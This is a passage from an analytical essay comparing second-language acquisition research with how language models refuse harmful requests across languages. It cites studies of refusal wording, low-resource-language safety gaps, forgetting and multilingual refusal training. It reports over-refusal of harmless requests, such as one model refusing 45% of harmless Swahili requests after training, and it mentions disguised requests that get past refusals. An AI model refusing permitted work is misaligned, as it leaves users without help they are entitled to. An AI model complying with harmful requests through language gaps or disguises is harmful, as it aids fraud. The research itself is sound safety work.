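Refusals also carry over better to languages a model knows well. A model that refuses a scam in Polish after English training shows positive transfer, so this pattern doesn't support Takahashi and Beebe, who expected negative transfer to increase with proficiency. It is more like another finding by Maeshiba and colleagues. Where Americans and Japanese judged a situation alike, learners generally apologised as both groups of native speakers did, and advanced learners did so more consistently. In both people and models, knowing the language better seems to let more of a useful habit carry over.

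### Knowing that the answer is no

The learners in these studies knew they had to refuse, because only a refusal fitted the gap they had to fill. They carried over their way of refusing from Japanese or Korean. Refusal training in English has to carry over the more basic decision of whether to refuse. A model may apologise in flawless Japanese and then write the scam message anyway, in which case the polite wording has carried over without the refusal.

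Second-language learners are sometimes unsure whether to refuse, not just how to word a refusal. Robinson asked Japanese learners of English what they were thinking as they filled in a questionnaire. One, responding to a request to serve as secretary of a student association, was unsure what to write, apparently in part because of a Japanese reluctance to say no. Several others thought refusing was more acceptable in America than in Japan, and their English refusals were relatively direct. These learners adjusted to what they thought American norms were, but English-only refusal training gives a model no examples of how norms differ elsewhere.

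### How models word their refusals

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how models refuse, using a coding scheme they based partly on Beebe's. They gave each of 16 models 200 harmful requests and used GPT-5.5 to code the 3,200 responses. GPT-5.5 first judged whether the model had done what the user asked, regardless of what the model claimed to be doing. If the model had not complied, GPT-5.5 coded the reason given and the wording of the refusal.

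Suppose a model responds to the request for a fake bank message with "I can't help with that. Tricking someone into revealing her PIN is fraud. I can explain how to spot these messages instead." The refusal is explicit because "I can't help" directly rejects the task. The reason is ethical because it concerns what is wrong with the act rather than the company's rules. Calling the act fraud also counts as a negative stance towards the request. The last sentence offers an alternative, and actually explaining how to spot scams would count as carrying one out. Under Beebe's scheme, the same response has a direct refusal, a reason and an alternative.

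About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and none contained a hedge. Only 3% began with an explanation. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals, cited a policy in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%, and gave no reason in 23%. They were often still helpful, offering an alternative in 55% of refusals and providing one in 39%.

This is much blunter than the refusals in the American questionnaires. The Americans in Sadler and Eröz's study gave an excuse or explanation in 71% of their refusals, and a plain "no" made up less than 7% of the formulas they used. But they were turning down invitations and requests for class notes. An American asked to help commit fraud is unlikely to soften the refusal with "I'd love to". A fair comparison would require people to refuse the same harmful requests as the models.

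The style of models' refusals also changes too quickly to be a property of English. In early 2024, models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, they apologised in between 0% and 4%. Style also differs between companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. If a model refuses bluntly in Japanese, it may be following its developer's style, which need not resemble the way Americans refuse.

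Li and colleagues' coding scheme could help test this. Researchers could give a model English-only refusal training, present the same harmful requests in English and Japanese, and ask Japanese speakers to write refusals to the Japanese versions. Suppose the model apologised in 3% of its English refusals and 5% of its Japanese ones, while the Japanese speakers apologised in 80% of theirs. By the standard Maeshiba and colleagues applied to learners, this would be good evidence of pragmalinguistic transfer, provided that the pattern did not come from English speakers' own refusals. The test would not work on a model that had also been trained on Japanese refusals, because it might have learned its style from those.

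Blunt refusals make such research easier, because a judge is unlikely to mistake "I can't help with that" for a promise to help. If a model refused with the Japanese phrase *zensho shimasu* ("I will deal with it appropriately"), a judge that took the phrase literally might well count it as agreement.

### An English accent in French and Chinese

English patterns appear in models' writing in other languages, at least outside refusals. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) had six models describe 3,722 topics in English, French and Chinese. They compared the results with Wikipedia articles on the same topics that were written in each language, not translated.

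To compare grammar, they represented each sentence as a tree showing which words depend on which, and calculated how similar the trees were. They then measured the difference between human and model writing as

$$D = \bar{k}_{hh} + \bar{k}_{mm} - 2\bar{k}_{hm}$$

where $\bar{k}_{hh}$ is the average similarity between human sentences, $\bar{k}_{mm}$ the average between model sentences, and $\bar{k}_{hm}$ the average between a human sentence and a model sentence. If the first two averages were 0.6 and the last 0.5, $D$ would be 0.2. If all three were 0.6, it would be 0, because a model's sentences would be no more different from human ones than human sentences are from each other.

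Every model differed more from human writing than two samples of human writing differed from each other. This was also true in English, so a high score alone does not prove English influence. Specific patterns in the Chinese written by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B are better evidence. The table shows how often three of these patterns occurred in 40,000 equal-length word sequences.

| Pattern | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama's Chinese |
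|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjectives joined by "and" | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary and verb, as in "he was named" | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun and preposition, as in "at the end of" | 300 | 3 | 22 |

Llama used all three patterns more often than Chinese writers did and less often than English writers did. Jarvis looked for something close to this when he compared learners' second language with their first. However, Guo and colleagues chose these patterns to illustrate English influence, so the table does not show how widespread that influence is.

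English may also influence a model through translated text. Guo and colleagues note that models often learn from translations, which tend to preserve patterns from the original. A model trained on Chinese translations of English refusals could therefore pick up an English accent in Chinese. This would be closer to Selinker's transfer of training than to language transfer, because the unnatural patterns would already be in the training examples.

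Unnatural Chinese is not always due to English, either. The models from Qwen, which is based in China, wrote less natural Chinese than Llama by these measures. Guo and colleagues suspect that training on text written by other models caused this. All six models are now old. The results make an English accent in refusals plausible but do not measure it, because descriptions of Wikipedia topics do not show when a model apologises or how directly it says no.

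### Harms that depend on the country

A model could refuse in perfect Thai and still misjudge which requests deserve a refusal in Thailand. In 2024 Aakanksha and colleagues distinguished global harms, which people around the world recognise, from local harms, which people need knowledge of a particular culture or history to recognise. The fake bank message is a global harm, while a post mocking Thailand's king could be a local one because insulting the monarchy is a serious crime there.

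If sociopragmatic transfer occurs in models, a model with American norms should help with some requests that only local people consider harmful and refuse others that only Americans find troubling. But it might also write a locally offensive post because it doesn't know the post is offensive. Researchers could rule out this explanation if the model writes the post but answers correctly when asked how local people would react to it.

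Most of the localised requests in Neuwinger et al. and Lee et al. don't test this, because people in any country would recognise the harm. A model with purely American norms could refuse to impersonate a bank in Seoul, because fraud is wrong by American standards too.

Locally written tests come closer to showing which requests a society thinks should be refused. IndoSafety, published in 2025, extends earlier lists of harms to reflect Indonesian society and covers formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. It found that models built for Indonesia often gave unsafe answers, especially in colloquial Indonesian and the regional languages. Foreign norms are unlikely to explain all of this, because people who speak formal and colloquial Indonesian live in the same society. The models may have been weaker in everyday speech and regional languages. UbuntuGuard, a 2026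 benchmark, draws on questions from African experts, but it tests models that screen conversations for harm, so it doesn't directly show which requests a chatbot would refuse.

It is also unclear which norms a model should follow. A Japanese learner of English in New York can try to refuse as people there do, but the language of a request often does not identify the user's country. Someone who asks in French where to buy cannabis may be in Montreal, where shops sell it legally, or in Paris, where it is illegal. This matters because models often justify refusals by saying that something is harmful, improper or illegal. In Li and colleagues' test, the models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice, a category that includes medical and legal questions. Laws about such advice vary more between countries than laws against murder do.

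Following local norms is not always right either. A law against mocking a king may protect the government more than it prevents harm, and a developer could reasonably decide not to enforce it. *Blind Refusal* reports that models often refuse to help people get round rules, even unjust or absurd ones. Most people, American or Thai, would probably make more exceptions, so a model's norms may not match those of any society.

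A developer may also want the same standards everywhere. If its published rules require this, a model that refuses the same requests in Jakarta as in Chicago is doing what the developer intended. Similarly, Maeshiba and colleagues cite research on Americans in Israel who kept a distinct way of speaking, apparently to preserve their identity. Researchers can ask immigrants why they do this, but they would need to control a model's training to find out whether its norms come from policy or transfer.

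Researchers could use a harmless norm that differs between countries, such as the drinking age, to test whether refusal training in English carries American norms abroad. They could train a model, only in English, to refuse to help plan parties where 18-year-olds will drink beer, which they cannot legally buy in the United States. They could then ask it in German to help plan such a party in Munich, where 18-year-olds can legally buy beer. If the training made the model refuse, it would have carried an American norm into a place where it does not apply. Asking about Munich in English and Chicago in German would show whether the model was responding to the language or the location.

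## Whether the gaps persist as fossilised errors do

Some people use a second language every day for decades and still make beginners' errors. If gaps in models' refusals resemble these errors, teaching a model to refuse in Zulu should have little lasting effect on how it answers in Zulu.

### Errors that outlast correction

Selinker called such a halt fossilisation. In 1978, he and John Lamendella defined it strictly as a permanent end to learning, short of the norms of the target language, in someone who still has the ability, opportunity and motivation to learn. Moskovsky and Ratcheva (2014), in *L2 Fossilization*, add two typical signs. Fossilised learners fluctuate, using the same structure sometimes correctly and sometimes wrongly, and they may backslide, becoming less accurate over time.

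Learners rarely stop improving in every part of a language at once. In *Fossilization in Adult Second Language Acquisition* (2004), ZhaoHong Han asks why adults fall short despite exposure, practice and motivation. In *Forty years later* (2013), Han presents the selective fossilisation hypothesis, which predicts where learners will stop improving. The risk is greatest when a usage is ordinary in the first language and learners hear only weak evidence of how the second language differs. English articles are a plausible example for Russian speakers, because Russian has none and the rules for "a" and "the" are hard to work out from listening.

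In 2003 Michael Long objected that most studies had not shown fossilisation. Testing a learner once cannot show that learning has stopped, however long she has lived in the country. Selinker had suggested following learners for two to five years, but a plateau that lasts five years may still end in the sixth. Many studies also did not report whether their learners had the ability, motivation and opportunity that the definition of fossilisation requires. Long preferred the term "stabilisation", which means a halt that may or may not be permanent.

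Long also noticed that researchers used "fossilisation" both for the halt in learning and for the mental process supposed to cause it, so it is circular to say that a learner stopped because she fossilised. *Stabilization*, a later book chapter, agrees with Long and looks for a cognitive mechanism behind stabilisation instead.

### Patty's past tense

The case of Patty, who grew up speaking Mandarin and Hokkien and moved to the United States as an adult, meets most of Long's requirements. The linguist Donna Lardiere recorded her conversations after Patty had lived there for about ten years, and again almost nine years later, when Patty was using English nearly all the time. In each of three recordings, Patty marked the past tense in only about 34% of the places where English requires it. She reliably distinguished "he" from "him", so not all of her English grammar had stalled.

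Patty had the most trouble with regular verbs. *Spoken and written production of inflectional morphology among L1 Mandarin speakers* (Gardner, Branigan and Chondrogianni, 2021) cites an accuracy of 5.8% in speech, so she nearly always said things like "yesterday I walk". But in writing, her accuracy was 78%. Lardiere discusses Patty's e-mails in *The Acquisition of Past Tense*.

Linguists disagree about the cause. Mandarin verbs have no past-tense ending, and Goad and White (2006) discuss the hypothesis that the category is permanently missing from such learners' English. Patty's writing makes this unlikely in her case. Pronunciation may have been part of her difficulty, since Mandarin words do not end in clusters like the one in "helped". But Goad and White also cite two Chinese speakers who pronounced the final *t* or *d* in every past participle but in only 63% of regular past-tense verbs,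 which end in the same sounds. In a study by Gardner and colleagues, Mandarin speakers describing pictures in English left out endings in writing as well as in speech. Many seem to have learned the ending without being able to produce it consistently.

Moskovsky and Ratcheva came to a different conclusion about Alex, a Russian physicist who had lived in an English-speaking country for about eight years. They recorded him twice, two years apart, and found no lasting improvement in his use of articles, where he made the most errors. They had expected that Alex knew the rules but failed to apply them when speaking. But his judgments of whether sentences were grammatical clearly differed from those of eight native speakers, so the problem was probably in his knowledge of the rules.

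Models' failures divide in a similar way. Some models detect that a request in a low-resource language is harmful and answer anyway, while others do not detect it. Models also fluctuate between refusing and answering. Neuwinger and colleagues filled each harmful template with several different sets of words. Between 60% and 100% of all harmful answers came from templates that a model refused in some versions and answered in others. The models always chose the most probable next token, so this variation was not due to chance. But a beginner who is improving quickly also fluctuates, so the variation does not show that a model's refusals have stopped improving.

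### Why learners stop

Researchers have proposed many causes of fossilisation, and four of them are easy to compare with models.

- **Age.** Children who start a second language before puberty, in good conditions, do not seem to fossilise. Most adults are at risk.
- **The first language.** Some fossilised errors follow first-language patterns, as Patty's missing endings follow Mandarin.
- **Sufficient success.** Listeners understand "yesterday I walk to work", so a learner can get by without the ending.
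- **Lack of correction.** Friends and colleagues seldom interrupt a conversation to correct someone's grammar.

None of these explains fossilisation on its own. Moskovsky and Ratcheva point out that people who receive plenty of correction also fossilise, that all adult learners show transfer whether or not they fossilise, and that learners in their thirties can stall long before age has much effect on their general ability to learn. Han regards biological maturity and the first language as the two factors that put learners in general at risk.

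Long himself suggested that errors fossilise because learners lose sensitivity to the language they hear. Learning depends on noticing when other people say something differently from how one would have said it, so a learner who no longer notices these differences gains nothing from more exposure. Moskovsky and Ratcheva reply that the loss of sensitivity also needs to be explained.

This kind of failure is unlikely in model training, because the training program calculates the mismatch between the model's output and each example and changes the parameters to reduce it. Patty may have overlooked the ending of "walked", but the program processes every Zulu refusal in the training data. Developers still have to include those refusals, and the model may learn the wrong lesson from them.

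### Networks learn the new language and lose the old

Researchers can test the effect of age directly in models, because they control when each language enters the training. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) looked for two effects seen in people. People who start a second language after early childhood usually learn it less well. Adults who stop hearing their first language mostly keep it, whereas young children may lose it. For example, Korean children adopted by French families later showed no recognition of Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

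Constantinescu and colleagues trained small models, with 125 or 137 million parameters, on 600 million tokens of English and 600 million of either German or Finnish. Some models alternated between the two languages from the start, like a child in a bilingual home. Others trained on one language and then only on the other, like an emigrant who never hears their first language again.

The models showed neither of the effects seen in humans. Models that started English late ended up about as good at it as the bilingual models, or better. Models that learned English first forgot nearly all of it after the switch to German or Finnish. Even when the researchers made 48 passes through the first-language text instead of six, the models still lost much of that language afterwards.

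Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on new data changes parameters that an old skill depended on, and nothing in the new data corrects the damage. Adult learners, by contrast, typically keep their first language and stall in the second. The models retained English when the researchers kept mixing it into the second stage of training.

They then made the models less able to change. A technique called elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Up to a constant factor, it is

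$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{2} + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the ordinary loss on the second language, $\theta_i$ is the current value of parameter $i$, and $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value at the end of first-language training. $F_i$ estimates how much the first language depends on that parameter, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is 20, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss when its $F_i$ is 0.5, but only 0.001 when its $F_i$ is 0.005. Training can therefore still adjust parameters that matter little to the first language.

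| Learner | Second language after a late start | First language once exposure stops |
|---|---|---|
| Human adults | Usually worse than after an early start | Mostly kept |
| Ordinary models | As good as after an early start, or better | Mostly lost |
| Models with the penalty | Much worse | Partly kept |

With the penalty, the models' English levelled off early and did not improve with further training. A halt despite continued exposure is close to what Selinker meant by fossilisation, but the researchers had to add the penalty to produce it. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that learning a first language does not by itself make a second one harder to learn. Their result is consistent with a biological cause in people, though they consider it only weak evidence for one.

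The penalty may also have made the first language matter more. In a smaller experiment with ten other languages and the programming language Java, English grammar scores showed no clear relation to how similar the first language was to English, except for some sign of one in the models with the penalty. This would fit Han's view that maturity and first-language influence work together.

Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found no clear human-like critical period effects in models that learn from sound. They trained the models on recordings of parents talking to small children in English, Japanese or French, and tested whether the models could tell words like "dig" and "dog" apart. Models that started English later were generally as good at it or better, and those trained longer on English as a first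 language forgot more of it rather than less.

In this experiment, no model that began with French or Japanese became as accurate in English as one trained on English alone. But the shortfall was largest after the least first-language training, which is the opposite of what a hardened first language would cause. Koga and colleagues suspect that their training procedure may be partly responsible.

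These models learned sounds and grammar, and refusing may work differently. Still, the experiments suggest that a model trained to refuse in English should readily learn to refuse in other languages, and that the main danger is losing an ability it already had.

### Refusal training in 44 languages

The training experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues test both expectations. The researchers expanded 2,000 harmful English requests into 44 languages and added general instructions to the mix of refusals and helpful answers. They trained the models to imitate the answers in one pass through this mix, then applied direct preference optimisation using pairs of answers the models had written themselves.

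The table shows the results in per cent. The first two columns are averages across languages other than English, on requests from a separate benchmark. The last column is the share of English mathematics problems the model solved.

| Model and stage | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, as released | 10.3 | 10.3 | 63.3 |
| After imitation | 3.0 | 13.4 | 50.3 |
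| After preference training | 1.4 | 6.3 | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, as released | 21.5 | 2.7 | 83.0 |
| After imitation | 4.3 | 28.4 | 75.6 |
| After preference training | 2.9 | 19.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 15.9 | 4.5 | 84.0 |
| After imitation | 1.7 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| After preference training | 2.0 | 5.3 | 68.5 |

A single pass through the examples removed most of the harmful compliance in all three models, whereas almost nine more years of English had no measurable effect on Patty's use of the past tense.

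The test requests came from the same kind of template as the training requests, so the improvement may be smaller on other requests. On MultiJail, which other researchers wrote, the Llama model's compliance in three low-resource languages fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. It also fell in English, from 1.6% to zero, so the model had not lost its English refusals while learning to refuse in other languages.

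The gains also reached the 16 test languages outside the training data, in Apertus and Olmo as well as in Llama.

| Model | 43 trained languages, before and after | 16 untrained languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |

Zulu and Hausa, neither of which was in the training data, account for nearly all of the remaining difference in Apertus. Training lowered its compliance only slightly in Zulu, and only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Without these two, the average for the untrained languages is 1.4%. Amharic and Yoruba had been the model's two worst languages, but both were in the training data, and compliance fell from 31.8% to 1.3% in Amharic and from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba. The gaps in Zulu and Hausa therefore look more like the result of missing training data than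 of an inability to learn. The Hausa gap also depended on the type of request, since the trained model answered none of the Hausa requests with local references.

Neuwinger and colleagues also gave the same training to versions of Apertus that had not yet been trained as assistants. This is the closest thing to a critical-period experiment for refusals. Harmful compliance ended at 1.4% for the finished Apertus 8B and 1.5% for the version without earlier post-training, and at 1.3% for both versions of Apertus 1.5. If earlier post-training had made the models' behaviour harder to change, the finished assistants should have learned less from the new examples. The comparison would be stronger if the earlier post-training had been only in English.

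### What the training cost

Olmo's over-refusal shows that closing one gap can open another. In English, it refused 10.1% of harmless requests after the training, compared with 10.3% before. In Swahili, one of the training languages, the rate rose from 0.3% to 45.1%, and in Estonian it rose from 0.4% to 43.6%. Olmo had learned to refuse in these languages, but not to limit its refusals to harmful requests. Some of the requests labelled harmless were probably mislabelled, but the same labels applied before the training.

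All three models also became worse at mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of their general instructions and the strength of the first training stage caused this. Such mild forgetting has no obvious counterpart in second-language learning, since mastering the past tense would not be expected to make Patty worse at arithmetic.

Mixing in other material can limit such losses, as continued English did for Constantinescu and colleagues' models. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained the unfinished Apertus 8B on safety examples alone, its score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 60.1% to 47.0%. When they added general instructions, it fell only to 58.9%. But the unfinished Olmo became better at mathematics after training on safety examples alone.

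Amharic is an exception, since Olmo's harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 23.1% even though the training data included Amharic. Perhaps the helpful answers improved Olmo's ability to write usable Amharic more than the refusals increased its tendency to refuse. If so, the earlier figure was low because Olmo could give little help in Amharic. That would fit its near-zero rate of refusing harmless Amharic requests before and after training.

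### Released models, further training and new generations

A gap in a released model lasts for as long as anyone uses that version, because the model's parameters are fixed. A model that writes the bank scam in Zulu in March will do so just as readily in October, however many people complain. A user can correct it during a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters. Calling the gap fossilised would be misleading, because a learner with fossilised errors keeps receiving evidence that could change her behaviour, and a released model does not.

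A gap could be called fossilised if it survived enough further training, in which the model receives correction. It would then resemble Patty's missing endings. So far the evidence suggests that most gaps are not fossilised, since they shrank after one round of training. The Zulu gap in Apertus is not a counterexample, because that round included no Zulu examples.

Olmo's Amharic is a better candidate, but Long's objection applies to it too. One measurement after one round of training cannot show that learning has stopped. Researchers would need to add more and better Amharic examples and find that compliance stayed high. They could do this in days instead of years, and they could train copies of the same model differently, which is impossible with Patty. If compliance did stay high, they could at first call this only stabilisation, because another training method might still reduce it.

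A gap can also recur from one generation of models to the next. Each newly trained model is a new learner, so this is more like successive classes making the same error because the school keeps the same textbook than like one person who stops improving. Selinker's concept of transfer of training describes this better than fossilisation does.

Selinker extended fossilisation to whole communities, citing Indian English, in which features that began as learners' errors became normal for later speakers. Models could pass on behaviour in a similar way, because developers often train them on other models' answers. For instance, Neuwinger and colleagues used refusals and helpful answers written by Google's Gemma 4. If a model that writes training data tends to refuse only in English, new models trained on that data may do the same.

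But gaps in leading models have narrowed since 2023, which counts against the idea that they are permanent. Apertus 1.5 also answered far fewer translated harmful requests than Apertus 8B, although it refused more harmless ones. The improvement was much smaller when Neuwinger and colleagues disguised the requests to get past refusals, with compliance falling from 31.8% to 24.6%. Testing only plainly worded requests would therefore overstate the improvement.

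### Gaps that nobody corrects

A defender of the analogy could reply that an easily corrected gap still lasts if nobody corrects it. Developers may lack refusal examples in Zulu, or a commercial reason to produce them. A person who receives the fake bank message in Zulu is no better off because the model could have been trained to refuse.

Refusal training data in other languages has been scarce. Neuwinger and colleagues note that native speakers who can write and check harmful requests are expensive, and that plain translation misses local context. Models could produce the examples cheaply, but their own refusal training often makes them refuse. The researchers avoid this by removing the harmful words from their templates before translation, and they have published the resulting data. Developers now have far less excuse for lacking refusal examples in those 44 languages. The shortage may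 continue for languages that models translate badly, such as Bashkir.

Of the four human causes of fossilisation, lack of correction fits this reply best, though in people it is at most a contributing cause. Fossilisation also requires, by definition, that the learner has had an opportunity to improve, and a model that was never trained on a refusal in Zulu has not had one.

Sufficient success applies in a looser sense. Patty's listeners understand her, so her missing endings cause few problems. When a model writes the scam message, the person who asked for it has what he wanted and no reason to complain, so the developer may not hear about the failure, especially if most customers and most safety tests use English. But Patty decides how much effort to put into her English, whereas the developer decides what a model is trained on. The developer may also have reasons to limit refusal training,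 since the training that made Olmo refuse more harmful requests also made it less useful to Swahili speakers.

Neither age nor the first language supports the reply. Earlier training did not stop the models from learning new refusals, and English refusal training usually helped in other languages.

If developers' priorities explain the gaps, refusals should be most reliable in the languages a company chooses to support, even when those languages have less text or are far from English. The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' test, it refused much more reliably in Thai, which Meta officially supports, than in Japanese or Korean, which Meta does not. But when Neuwinger and colleagues tested the released model on translated requests, it complied with 20.2% in Thai, 21.2% in Japanese and 30.7% in Korean. On requests with local references, it complied most often in Thai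 of the three, at 31.9%.
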